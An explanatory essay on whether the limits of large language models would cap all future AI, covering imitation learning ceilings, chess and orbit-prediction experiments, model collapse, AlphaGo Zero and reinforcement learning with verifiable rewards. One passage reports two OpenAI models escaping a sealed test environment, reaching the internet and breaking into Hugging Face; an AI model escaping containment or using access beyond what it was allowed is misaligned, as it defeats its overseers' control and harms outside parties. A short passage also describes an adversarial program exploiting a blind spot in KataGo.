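# Do the limits of large language models limit future AI?

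## The argument and what it assumes

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that learns from a very large body of writing to predict the next piece of text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on LLMs. The companies behind these systems often say their goal is artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine with the full range of human mental abilities, or superintelligence, a machine well beyond that. Many researchers doubt that LLMs can reach either goal. Some people go further and claim that because LLMs cannot exceed human intelligence, no AI ever will. The two claims need different evidence, and telling them apart takes some knowledge of how an LLM works.

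### How an LLM is made and used

A neural network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, adds the results and passes on an output that depends on the sum. Training adjusts these weights. In the usual procedure, which Sublime (2024) describes in *The AI Race*, the network produces an output for an example and a program measures how far it is from the desired output. The error then travels back through the layers, and each weight shifts slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, has 175 billion weights.

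For an LLM, the examples are stretches of text. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and the network assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Suppose the text runs "The capital of France is" and the next token is "Paris". The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to "Paris", which is about 0.1 if that probability was 90 percent and about 4.6 if it was 1 percent. Training lowers the average penalty over hundreds of billions of tokens or more. Nobody has to label the examples, because the correct answer is the token that comes next in the text. The result is a base model, which continues text and does little else. Given a question, it may well continue with more questions.

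Developers then train the base model further, often by reinforcement learning (RL), in which the system tries actions and training adjusts its weights to make rewarded actions more likely. The reward can come from people who compare answers or from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests. A reward from an automatic check is called a verifiable reward. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026) separates these stages, defining LLMs by their "next or missing word prediction objective" and treating RL from human feedback as a supplement.

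The model computes probabilities for the next token, and a program draws one token at random in proportion to them, which is called sampling. The program then adds the token to the text and runs the model again. The same question can therefore get different answers. Before answering, many current models produce a chain of thought, which is intermediate text that becomes part of their input. Other software can also act on the output. If the text is a command to run a search or calculation, a program runs it and adds the result to the text. An agent is an LLM running in a loop of this kind. Riemer and Peter (2026), in *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI*, stress that the weights stay fixed throughout, and that the agent's goal is outside the model, in text that the software feeds back in at every cycle.

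People who discuss what LLMs cannot do tend to conflate four things. The architecture is the layout of the network's computation, nearly always a transformer, which processes all positions of its input in parallel through a fixed number of layers. The training data are what the network learns from. The training objective is what the network is trained to do, such as predict the next token or pass a test. The surrounding system is everything else, including the sampling method, tools, stored notes and the loop that calls the model repeatedly. An engineer can change any one of these without changing the others. For example, a transformer can learn from images, and the same model can run with or without a search engine, without retraining.

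A typical list of complaints about large language models covers several different features, each of which would need a different repair. In *Why Large Language Models Cannot Achieve Artificial General Intelligence or Artificial Superintelligence*, Stal (2025) objects that information flows only one way through a transformer's layers (architecture), that next-token prediction favours correlation over causal understanding (objective), that the training text is a static snapshot with no bodily experience in it (data), and that the model keeps no lasting memory of its conversations. The missing memory is partly a limit of the frozen weights and partly a limit of the surrounding system, which could store notes.

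### The argument in steps

Written out, the stronger claim runs as follows.

1. LLMs cannot exceed human intelligence.
2. Whatever limits LLMs limits every other kind of AI too.
3. So no AI will exceed human intelligence.

The argument is valid, so anyone who accepts steps 1 and 2 must accept step 3. But step 1 is only about LLMs, and AI includes other kinds of machines. Deep Blue, the IBM system that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, used hand-written rules and searched 200 million positions a second. AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program, learned Go by playing against itself, without using any human games. Neither is an LLM, so conclusions about LLMs can't be extended to machines like these without a further premise, which step 2 supplies. Step 2 does not follow from step 1, since one class of machines can have a defect that others lack.

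A weaker conclusion is that AI beyond human level is merely far off. *Education Paradigm Shift To Maintain Human Competitive Advantage Over AI* (2025) makes the modest claim that the flaws of LLMs "will stay for quite some time". The weaker conclusion does not need step 2, only the claim that a replacement for LLMs will be slow to arrive. That is a forecast about research, and it depends in part on whether LLMs themselves speed that research up. According to Brown University's account of his lecture, *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026), LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, said that within five years researchers might "at the very best" be convinced that they are on a good path. He holds that view and still thinks step 3 is plainly false.

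### Four meanings of "exceed human intelligence"

The lowest proposed limit is the level of an average person. David Cropley, an engineering professor, told the University of South Australia (2025) that the creativity of LLMs tops out at 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, which he equates with "the level of an average human". This limit, if real, is far below expert work and applies only to creativity.

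The next meaning is the level of the best expert in a single field. Machines passed this level in chess in 1997 and have since passed it in Go, as Sublime, a critic of neural networks, grants. Step 3 is already false under this meaning.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, sets a much harder bar for AGI, close to matching the best experts in every field at once. As Kahn (2026) reports in *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is*, Hassabis wants a system with all human cognitive capabilities, "and I mean all", including those of the most admired scientists and artists. No person meets that standard, because experts specialise, so a machine that only matched each expert would outdo every individual. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), including LeCun, doubt that humans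 are general at all. They would rather ask whether a system can "learn to exceed humans at anything important that we can do", which tests the skills it can learn instead of those it already has.

The highest bar for AI is the performance of organised groups of people. Rodriguez Louro and Rodger (2026), in *Why comparisons between AI and human intelligence miss the point*, argue that even the most advanced human ideas come from shared language, institutions and learning across generations, and that well-organised, diverse groups can outperform their most able members. On that view, the right comparison would be with a laboratory or a whole scientific field. Kahn similarly describes superintelligence as AI "smarter than all humans combined".

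What counts as evidence depends on which bar is chosen. A commentary in *Nature* declared that LLMs are already AGI by the standard that people apply to one another. *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought* (Salvaggio, 2026) disputes that commentary. The commentary's claim could be true even if LLMs remained far below the best experts in every field. Evidence that LLMs fall short of a whole scientific community does not establish whether they fall short of an individual scientist. Whether the numbered argument holds is an open question only for the two higher bars.

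### Who accepts which step

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, rejects step 1. According to Kahn, Amodei told an audience in Davos in January 2026 that AI models would reach "Nobel-level" research in multiple fields within two years.

LeCun accepts step 1 and rejects the rest. "We're never going to get to human-level intelligence by training LLMs," he said in Davos that same week, because he thinks a system must learn from the physical world and not from text alone. Yet in a post from his time at Meta, which The Decoder quotes in *'Apex species'*, he had "no doubt" that AI would one day be "more intelligent than humans in all the domains that humans can handle". Hassabis holds a similar view but expects AGI sooner, saying "maybe we need one or two more breakthroughs before we'll get to AGI". Cropley similarly says that expert-level creativity "would require new architecture".

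Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares leave step 1 open and deny step 2. They write that "other approaches may achieve superintelligence soon, even if LLMs don't" in *Could LLMs advance all the way to superintelligence?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

Stal's titles make stronger claims than his text. The German technology site heise published a version of his essay as *On the limits of large language models and the unattainability of AGI and ASI* (ASI is artificial superintelligence), but he writes there only that LLMs "may not bridge the gap". In the full essay he grants that future breakthroughs "could potentially overcome some or all of these limitations". He therefore accepts step 1 with a hedge and explicitly declines to take step 2.

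Riemer and Peter, at the University of Sydney, do not make the inference either. They write about the systems that companies sell today and reject the comparison that all three steps depend on: "There is no single ladder that humans and machines are climbing." They say an LLM already outperforms nearly everyone at drafting a contract and is hopeless at things any child can do. We can't infer from this what some other machine might do.

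Landgrebe and Smith (2026) do hold step 3, but for a different reason. In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, they maintain that "no machine will ever achieve artificial general intelligence" because human intelligence comes from a complex system, mathematics can model such systems only in part, and a computer can only run the models it has. They regard LLMs as one of these partial models. If they are right, step 3 holds whatever LLMs turn out to do. LLM failures would therefore not strengthen their case, as they concede about failed benchmarks.

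Few serious authors explicitly defend the whole inference from the limits of language models to the limits of future AI. They usually make it implicitly, by starting with language models and then switching to AI in general. Landymore, in *Large Language Models Will Never Be Intelligent, Expert Says*, quotes an essay in which Benjamin Riley argues from neuroscience that language is distinct from thought, which is a point about language models. A few lines later, the claim is about "an AI system", which will be "forever trapped" in the vocabulary of its training data. Rodriguez Louro and Rodger make a similar move from models that learn from text to "AI" in general, though they qualify it with the words "until machines can participate" in collective and embodied thinking.

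### Extending the limits to all neural networks

Sublime comes closest to arguing for step 2. He tries to show that the limits apply to deep neural networks in general, including game-playing systems and image generators as well as LLMs. He calls his analysis "valid for current AI systems and for most systems to come", which depends on a forecast that deep learning will stay dominant for decades and still allows for exceptions. He ends with a weaker conclusion, that current systems are "very far from achieving AGI". He also faults neural networks for lacking symbolic learning, the use of explicit rules and structured data, so a design that had it would escape that part of his criticism.

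Sublime's arguments concern features that neural networks really do share. One is that a network's input and output layers are fixed, and changing them means training again from scratch. Sublime infers from this that it is "absolutely impossible" for an AI to connect to systems it was not supposed to reach, as AIs do in films. He describes the network correctly, but his conclusion is about the whole system, and events have since contradicted it. Riemer and Peter recount how, in July 2026, two OpenAI models got out of a sealed test environment, reached the open internet and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. Their output format had not changed, but the surrounding system turned their text into commands.

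He also argues that learning by gradient descent requires an objective with a derivative, which is hard to write down when nobody knows the best answer, and that it can't accommodate hard rules. His own account of AlphaGo, the predecessor of AlphaGo Zero, weakens both points. DeepMind didn't need a list of best moves because the program could improve by playing itself. DeepMind also combined the network with a tree search that follows the rules of Go exactly.

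The most ambitious argument concerns self-improvement. Sublime measures how far a trained system's competence extends beyond the examples it learned from. He assumes, without deriving it, that for a fixed architecture this gain shrinks to zero as the number of examples grows. Repeated rounds of self-training would then have to level off. Even if the assumption holds, performance could level off above human level as easily as below it. By Sublime's own account, AlphaGo Zero became too strong for any human player to beat. He objects that changing the architecture means training the new network from scratch, but that makes the change expensive without limiting what the new network can achieve.

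*Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks* (Bui, 2025) makes a similar argument. Bui writes that AGI "cannot emerge from current neural network paradigms regardless of scale", and then outlines what a machine with genuine intelligence would need. So even the papers that extend step 1 furthest beyond LLMs do not extend it to all machines.

### The shared-cause test

Justifying step 2 requires identifying what causes a limit in LLMs, because the limit carries over to another design only if its cause is present there too.

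Propeller aircraft, for example, stay below the speed of sound. The tip of a propeller blade moves through the air faster than the aircraft does, because it spins as well as travels forward. As the tip nears the speed of sound, shock waves form on it, drag climbs steeply and extra engine power yields little extra thrust. A supersonic jet avoids this problem because its inlet slows the incoming air before it reaches the engine's blades. Concorde carried passengers at twice the speed of sound, which an engineer who knew only propellers might have thought impossible for any aircraft. The speed of light, by contrast, comes from the structure of space and time, so it limits every vehicle, including any built in the future.

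Applying the test requires knowing the cause, which is disputed for LLMs. Carlini writes in *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"* that he once believed deep networks might prove a dead end, as earlier methods did. He now points out that physical laws explain why no tower or hot-air balloon will reach the Moon, and that "no such physical law exists for LLMs". Even if the cause is known and a new design lacks it, that removes only one reason to expect failure, and the design may still fail for other reasons.

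The candidates for the cause differ greatly in how far they would reach:

- Human training data. A ceiling on imitation would bind any system that learns only by copying people, whatever its architecture.
- Training by reward. If RL only brings out abilities that a base model already has, systems that start from human text inherit the problem. A system that learns from nothing but its own trials might not.
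- The network's computation. A fixed number of layers restricts what a transformer can work out in one pass, and other networks, or a transformer with a chain of thought, can take more steps.
- Fixed weights. A model that stops learning when its training ends cannot gain lasting skill from its work, but freezing the weights is a choice that developers make.
- Learning from text. If understanding requires contact with the physical world, the limit falls on every system without such contact, and on no robot that learns by acting.
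- The limits of computation in general. Some problems defeat every computer, and a limit of this kind would be the counterpart of the speed of light, provided that human brains do not fall under it as well.

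## Whether a model trained on human writing stops at human level

A base model's training penalty is lowest when its probabilities match the patterns in text that people wrote. A theorem supports part of the intuition that this limits the model to human level, but the intuition fails where the theorem's assumptions don't hold.

### The case for a ceiling

In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) compared ways of getting an AI system to do what its user wants. One was imitation learning, in which the system copies recorded human behaviour. They doubted it would stay competitive for long, because a perfect imitator "can only perform as well as the source". They also pointed out that recorded behaviour leaves out much of the thinking behind it. For example, a mathematician may solve a problem by noticing that it resembles one from another field,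 and the published proof need not mention the resemblance. An imitator that learns only from the proof may well perform worse than its source.

Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) identify a different reason for a limit in *Conditioning Predictive Models*. They treat an LLM as a predictor and ask what people could safely get from it by having it predict human authors. Even if a prompt describes a team of scientists more gifted than any alive, the model is still predicting people, so it can only do what "some conceivable human or group of humans" could do.

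Hubinger and colleagues put that ceiling very high, at whatever a group of highly capable people could accomplish under perfect conditions in, say, five years. A model that reached it would outperform every individual and rival the organised groups that set the highest bar for AI. For safety, they rule out prompts that would lead the model to predict the output of other AI systems, because such a system might be hostile and an accurate prediction of it would be too. Without that rule, their argument gives no limit at human level.

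Leike and colleagues also allow an exception. They write that when imitators outperform people, it is typically by acting faster and smoothing out human inconsistencies. How much smoothing can achieve can be worked out mathematically.

### When an imitator can beat its experts

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, start from a group of k experts, who might be chess players. Write f₁(y|x) for the probability that expert 1 plays move y in position x, and so on up to f_k. For each position in the training data, chance picks one of the experts, all equally likely, and that expert supplies the move. The data then follow the average of the experts, known as a mixture:

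m(y|x) = [f₁(y|x) + … + f_k(y|x)] / k

Each move earns a reward, and a player's score R is the average reward over a set of test positions. Transcendence means the model scores higher than the best expert: R(model) > max R(fᵢ).

Under plain imitation this never happens. The training penalty is lowest when the model's probabilities equal those in the data, so a learner with unlimited data and a free choice of functions ends up with m. The expected reward in a position is the sum of the rewards of the possible moves, each weighted by its probability. Averaging the experts' probabilities therefore averages their scores:

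R(m) = [R(f₁) + … + R(f_k)] / k ≤ max R(fᵢ)

An average cannot exceed its largest member, which completes the proof. This limit is lower than the ceiling Leike and colleagues described, since the model scores only as well as the average expert. More data or a bigger network won't help, because the proof already assumes that both are unlimited.

But the proof assumes that the model draws its moves in proportion to m, and it can be run differently. Sampling software has a setting called temperature, written τ, which usually raises every probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to add up to 1. At τ = 1 the probabilities stay the same, and as τ approaches 0 the probability of the most likely move approaches 1. Zhang and colleagues prove that if always playing the most likely move beats the best expert, then sampling at any low enough temperature does too.

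A small example shows why it might. Half of the test positions are openings and half are endgames. Every position offers three moves, one right (reward 1) and two wrong (reward 0). Expert A always finds the right move in openings and plays at random in endgames, while expert B does the reverse, so each scores ½ × 1 + ½ × ⅓ = ⅔ on average. In both openings and endgames, an equal mixture of the two experts gives the right move a probability of (1 + ⅓)/2 = ⅔ and each wrong move ⅙.

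| Player | Openings | Endgames | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 1 | ⅓ | ⅔ |
| Expert B | ⅓ | 1 | ⅔ |
| Model at τ = 1 | ⅔ | ⅔ | ⅔ |
| Model at τ = ½ | 8/9 | 8/9 | 8/9 |
| Model playing its most likely move | 1 | 1 | 1 |

At low temperature, the model picks the move that has the most weight in the mixture. In an opening, A puts all their weight on the right move, while B, who doesn't know openings, spreads theirs over three moves, so the right move wins. This also works with a single expert whose mistakes are random, because the best move still comes up more often than any particular blunder. The model doesn't find a move that was beyond everybody in either case, since even with two experts, A already knew every opening and B every endgame.

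The vote fails when the experts share an error. Suppose that in endgames both A and B fall for the same tempting capture 60 percent of the time and play the right move 40 percent of the time, and that they play openings as before. A now scores (1 + 0.4)/2 = 0.7 and B about 0.37. At low temperature the model plays its most likely move, which is right in every opening and wrong in every endgame, so it scores 0.5, worse than A. Lowering the temperature has turned a mistake the experts make 60 percent of the time into one the model makes every time. Shared misconceptions are common in human writing, where people copy them from one another.

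### The chess experiment

To find out whether real players' mistakes cancel, Zhang and colleagues trained transformers with 50 million weights on games from the chess site Lichess, which published about a billion of them between January and October 2023. They built three versions, using only games by players rated up to 1000, 1300 or 1500. The training data gave each game as a string of characters, such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3", along with the final result. It did not include the rules, a picture of the board or the players' ratings. Each model then played 300 games against the chess program Stockfish at three strengths, and it lost any game in which five attempts failed to produce a legal move.

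At a temperature of 0.001, the 1000 model and the 1300 model both played at a rating of around 1500. The 1000 model, trained only on players rated 1000 or below, therefore played several hundred points above all of them, purely by taking what was in effect their majority vote on each move. At higher temperatures the advantage disappeared, as the theory predicts.

Most of the gain came from a few positions. Low temperature raised the 1000 model's estimated chance of winning by about 2 percentage points per move on average, but by more than 5 in some positions. This fits how weak players lose. They play sensibly for a while and then blunder, and different players make different blunders.

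The 1500 model did not outperform the players in its training data. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the games were not varied enough, and they found that in common positions the moves of players up to 1500 were less varied than those of players up to 1000. They suggest that a player rated 1000 may be roughly a 1500 player with random errors added, but that the gap between a 1500 player and a 2000 player isn't just random error. The 1500 player lacks knowledge, and a vote among players who lack the same knowledge won't supply it.

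That failure matters more to the question of superhuman AI than the two successes. Lichess starts every newcomer at a rating of 1500, so the experiment raised beginners' play only to an ordinary club level. Zhang and colleagues warn that the removal of errors is no evidence that a model can devise solutions beyond a human expert. They also found that lower temperatures improved several language models' answers to questions about Wikipedia passages, but that test did not compare the models with the people who wrote the text.

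### Pooling what different people know

The proof against plain imitation also depends on every expert being equally likely to supply the example. But lawyers write most of the text about contracts, and astronomers write most of the text about stars. If A and B have their original abilities, but A supplies 90 percent of the opening moves and B supplies 90 percent of the endgame moves, the mixture plays the right move with probability 0.9 + 0.1 × ⅓, or about 0.93, so the model beats both experts at τ = 1 without a vote.

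*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) calls this skill selection, and calls the cancelling of random errors skill denoising. It adds skill generalization, in which the model combines pieces of knowledge that no single expert has all of. For two experts, the paper proves that selection at τ = 1 works only if the expert who does better on a question also tends to write about it more.

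They tested all three with a network of facts about fictional people and places, which could not have been in any existing model's training data. Each simulated expert knew part of the network and held false beliefs about the rest. The models learned from short paragraphs written by these experts.

In the denoising experiment, each expert was right about only 20 percent of the facts. GPT-2, a small older model, was trained on data from 100 such experts and answered over 80 percent of the questions correctly when it always gave its most likely answer. On nearly every question, most experts were wrong, but their wrong answers differed, so the true answer was still the most common. When the model instead sampled answers in proportion to their probability (τ = 1), its accuracy stayed near that of a single expert.

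For selection, the facts fell into 5,000 areas of expertise, and each expert knew 1 or 10 percent of the whole. When there were enough experts and they mostly kept to their own subjects, the model came close to perfect accuracy. Chatbots already exceed individuals in this way, since no one person can discuss cryptography, international law and Dostoevsky with equal competence.

Generalization was harder. One expert might know who wrote a novel and another where that writer was born, so neither can name the birthplace of the novel's author. Abreu and colleagues trained a model with a billion weights on 80,000 two-step facts for which one expert knew both steps, then tested it on cases where different experts knew the two steps. It got 34 percent right, against 20 percent for simple statistical shortcuts. Rewording the training paragraphs raised this to 37 percent. When the model first wrote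 out the intermediate fact, as a chain of thought, accuracy rose above 60 percent, because each step was then a fact that one of the experts knew.

Combining known facts can produce real discoveries. In 1986 Don Swanson, an information scientist, noticed that one body of medical papers reported that fish oil makes blood less viscous, while another reported that patients with Raynaud's syndrome, a circulation disorder, have unusually viscous blood. The two groups of researchers did not cite each other. Swanson proposed fish oil as a treatment, and a later clinical trial gave some support to the idea. A model that could reliably make such connections across all of science would be very useful, but it would still be combining facts that were already published. Abreu and colleagues acknowledge that their framework "does not capture the idea of *skill discovery*", which means learning to do something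 that none of the sources could do even in part. If imitation has a limit, it is most likely in skill discovery.

### Predicting the world through its records

Some human writing records people's choices, which are only as good as the people who made them. Much of it also records things that nobody chose, such as temperatures, share prices and the output of computer programs. A model that predicts these records is predicting the processes that produced them.

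*How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?*, a page on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, makes this argument with a thought experiment. In the late 1500s, the astronomer Tycho Brahe recorded the positions of the planets but never worked out the laws of their motion. In the thought experiment, an AI is trained on texts from before his death in 1601 and has to predict each entry in his journal. The better it predicts Mars, including the dates on which Mars appears to reverse direction in the sky, the smaller its penalty. Those dates depend on how the planets move, so training would strengthen whatever parts of the network modeled that motion, even if Brahe never understood it.

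Hubinger and colleagues make the same point more generally by comparing training text to a camera's output. A network has to model the world in front of the camera to predict the picture. Modeling only the author would likewise not be enough to predict text, because what people write depends heavily on their surroundings. They expect diminishing returns, however, with the model representing things far removed from the text less accurately.

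The Brahe argument works as an objection to a ceiling in principle, because nothing in the training objective limits a model to the writer's level of understanding. The argument doesn't settle what training will find in practice, and even by the page's own account, modern LLMs "look like they're not quite there yet".

It also matters how much understanding a model needs to predict the records. Kepler, who inherited Brahe's data, rejected an early theory of Mars's orbit because it missed the observations by 8 arcminutes, about a quarter of the width of the full Moon. A mismatch like that would raise a model's penalty, so training would push it towards Kepler's answer, an ellipse. But once the remaining errors are smaller than those of Brahe's instruments, learning a theory of gravity would lower the penalty on the journal by almost nothing. Newton's theory was useful because it also covered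 tides, cannonballs and falling fruit. A model might need records of all of these before learning about gravity lowered its penalty by much.

### What a model of orbits learned

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) ran something close to the Brahe experiment. They simulated 10 million solar systems, wrote the planets' positions as sequences of tokens and trained a transformer with 109 million weights to predict the next position. Its predictions for solar systems outside its training data were nearly perfect, with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 means the predictions match the true values exactly.

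Vafa and colleagues then checked whether the model had learned Newtonian mechanics. If it had, it should need only a little extra training to predict the gravitational force on a planet, which follows from the masses and the distance. Its force predictions were poor. The researchers had a program search for a formula that fitted them, and it returned a different, meaningless formula for each of five samples of solar systems. In one formula, the force depended on the cosine of the cosine of a mass and not on distance. The program found Newton's law every time when it used the predictions of a comparison model that had received the true masses, positions and velocities.

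This result supports the Brahe argument's claim about prediction but not its claim about scientific insight. A network trained only on planets' positions learned to forecast orbits far better than Brahe could, though it had error-free data on millions of solar systems. Like Kepler, it could predict where a planet would go next, but this skill did not carry over to Newton's question of what force keeps the planets in orbit. The simulation may have made this failure almost inevitable. It left out the planets' pull on one another, so every orbit was an exact ellipse and knowledge of forces could not have improved the predictions.

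In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced the failure to particular design choices. The original study had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a separate token, without encoding that bin 3,000 is next to bin 3,001. The network only partly learned which bins were neighbours, and without reliable distances it had little chance of finding a law that depends on distance. Liu and colleagues instead fed in the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise during training so that small errors would not build up.

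The network then learned ellipses. When it was given the last 100 positions, its internal activity encoded the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² about 0.998) and the gravitational force less well (about 0.9). When it was given only the last two positions, it encoded the force better than the dimensions, with an R² of about 0.999 for the force. A Newtonian calculation needs two positions to determine where the planet is and how fast it is moving.

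So a transformer can represent Newton's forces, and the failure that Vafa and colleagues found is not inherent to the architecture. But the network with the longer context learned Kepler's ellipses and predicted better, so training for accuracy alone would favour the ellipses. The researchers got a network to learn Newton's forces by restricting its input, and they chose that restriction because they already knew the law. They also looked for forces inside the network but did not repeat the test of whether it could use them on a new task. None of this shows what a much larger model would do with text on every subject, where one law might help to predict many kinds of record.

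### The supply of text

The supply of human writing for models to imitate is limited. In 2024 Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated the usable stock of public text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a plausible range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. If the trend at the time continued, developers would be training on all of it sometime between 2026 and 2032. Reusing text can help a little. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that training on the same text up to four times helps nearly as much as training on fresh text. A shortage would slow the progress of models that learn mainly from human text, but it would not set a limit at human level in particular, because models could run out of text when they are well below that level or well above it.

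Text written by models is the obvious substitute for human writing, but training on it can damage a model. Suppose one sentence in a thousand states some rare fact, and a model generates 1,000 sentences to train its successor. The chance that the fact appears in none of them is 0.999 to the power 1,000, or about 37 percent, and once it is gone, no later generation can recover it. Low temperature makes this worse because it removes rare truths along with rare mistakes. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues demonstrated the effect in *Nature* in 2024 by training a series of models, each on the output of the one before. By the ninth generation, a passage about medieval buildings had become a list of jackrabbits of various colours.

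Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied the same year that developers keep their old data. When the researchers added each model generation's output to the original human text instead of replacing that text, the errors stayed bounded. Collapse is therefore avoidable, but the generated text doesn't become a source of new knowledge unless something outside the model, such as a program that checks proofs, separates good output from bad.

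### Whether other designs share this limit

The proof by Zhang and colleagues is not specific to transformers. The learner can be any function, so the proof also applies to architectures not yet invented, provided that engineers train them to match human output and sample from them at τ = 1. Experiments also suggest that limits can extend beyond transformers. Vafa and colleagues also trained five kinds of network, only one of them a transformer, on moves from the board game Othello. All five usually predicted legal moves but did poorly on new tasks that required knowledge of the whole board. They had tended to learn just enough about the board to tell which moves were allowed.

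This limit therefore comes from training a model to match human data, and replacing the transformer would not remove it. We can infer from LLMs that other AI systems will share the limit, but only if those systems learn in the same way. Even systems that do can outperform every individual they learn from, so "human level" is the wrong name for their limit. They can do this by cancelling out individuals' errors, by drawing on the right specialist and, less reliably, by combining facts that no single person knew all of. None of the experiments shows imitation alone producing a skill that all of its sources lacked.

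The argument does not apply to a system with a different objective or different data. AlphaGo Zero trained without human games, so it was not limited to the level of the best human player. The argument applies only partly to most current LLMs, because their developers follow imitation with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers whether or not a person would have written them.

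## Learning from results instead of from people

Reinforcement learning can reward a system for doing something no person has done, so it offers a way past the limit of imitating people. Two game-playing programs show how far this can go under ideal conditions. Language models also learn from results, but under worse conditions, and researchers disagree about whether this training gives them new abilities or only makes existing ones more reliable.

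### How AlphaGo Zero learned

AlphaGo Zero, the DeepMind program that learned Go without human games, combines a neural network with a search. For any position, the network outputs a probability p for each legal move and a number v from −1 to 1 that estimates who will win. The search uses these outputs to explore 1,600 lines of play from the current position, favouring moves that have a high p or have led to good positions so far. The program then chooses its move according to π, the share of these lines that began with each move.

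The shares are usually better than the network's first guess. Suppose the network gives move A a probability of 60 percent and move B 5 percent, but the search finds a strong reply to A and none to B. Move B might then end up with 70 percent of the tries. When the game is over, the result z is 1 for the winner and −1 for the loser. For each position, training adjusts the weights to make this quantity smaller (leaving out a term that keeps the weights small):

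(z − v)² − Σ π log p

The first term pulls the network's estimate towards the actual result. The second pulls its move probabilities towards the shares from the search, so B's probability rises from 5 percent towards 70. The next search uses the improved network and finds even better moves, which become the next training targets.

According to DeepMind (2017), play was completely random at first. That was enough to start the loop, because even a random game of Go ends with a winner. DeepMind also added noise to the move probabilities at the start of each search, so every legal move had some chance of being tried.

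After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. DeepMind then trained a larger network for 40 days, and it beat a later version, AlphaGo Master, by 89 games to 11. Master had won 60 online games against top professionals without a loss. It used much the same algorithm as AlphaGo Zero but had started by learning from human games.

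DeepMind also compared the two ways of learning by training the same kind of network to predict human experts' moves. That network predicted their moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours of training. In Axios' *New AlphaGo AI learns without help from humans* (2017), the computer scientist Satinder Singh concludes that systems like AlphaGo Zero "can perform much better than those that rely on human expertise". AlphaGo Zero also learned in a different order from people. Beginners at Go soon learn about ladders, which are long chases across the board, but AlphaGo Zero only mastered them late in its training.

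The method also worked for other games. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) introduced AlphaZero, which used nearly the same algorithm for chess, Go and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. In a 1,000-game match against Stockfish that DeepMind reported in 2018, AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew the rest. It examined about a thousandth as many positions per second as Stockfish did, so its strength had to come from judging positions well.

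### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for ideas in AlphaZero that human players did not have. They searched the network's internal activity for patterns linked to choosing particular plans. They kept a pattern only if a weaker version of AlphaZero could learn it from example positions and it fitted AlphaZero's games better than it fitted games between people.

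Four top grandmasters then solved puzzles built on these concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions and tried new puzzles on the same concepts. All four improved. Four players are too few to measure the size of the effect, and some of the improvement could have come from practice with unfamiliar puzzles. Even so, the result is evidence that AlphaZero's advantage includes ideas that the best human players lacked and could learn. AlphaZero did not learn these ideas from human games, so this is the skill discovery that was missing from the experiments on imitation.

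### What games provide

AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero rule out a general ceiling at human skill, but they don't show that the same method works everywhere, because board games are unusually well suited to it. The rules are exact, so a simulated game is as good as a real one. Games can be simulated quickly enough for a program to play millions in three days, and the final score of each is beyond dispute.

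Even under these conditions, a program learns only about the situations that come up. In 2023 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program solely to beat KataGo, a superhuman Go program that had also learned by self-play. Their program won over 97 percent of its games against KataGo, although human amateurs could beat Wang and Gleave's program. Its most effective strategy was to get KataGo to build a circular group of stones, because KataGo misjudged the danger to such groups. Good players rarely aim for these positions, so KataGo had little practice with them.

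### Rewarding a language model for correct answers

To train an LLM with verifiable rewards, developers give it a maths problem with a known answer, or a programming task with tests, and sample several attempts. A correct attempt earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0. A common algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares each attempt with the others in its group:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

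If two attempts out of eight are correct, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct attempt has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes every token of the correct attempts more likely and every token of the wrong ones less likely, in proportion to the advantages.

The big difference from Go is that training can't start from random play. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the chance of producing a particular 20-token answer at random is 1 in 10¹⁰⁰. Developers therefore start from a base model, which already writes plausible solutions. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, call this prior knowledge a "double-edged sword". It makes the first rewards possible, but it also makes nearly every attempt resemble something the base model would have written.

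### What pass@k measures

To find out whether RL adds abilities, researchers compare the trained model with its base model over many attempts. Their measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

and the score on a test is the average over its problems. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 1 percent of the time. After RL, it solves the first 90 percent of the time and the second never.

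| Model | Problem 1, per attempt | Problem 2, per attempt | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1% | 1% | 1% | 92% |
| After RL | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

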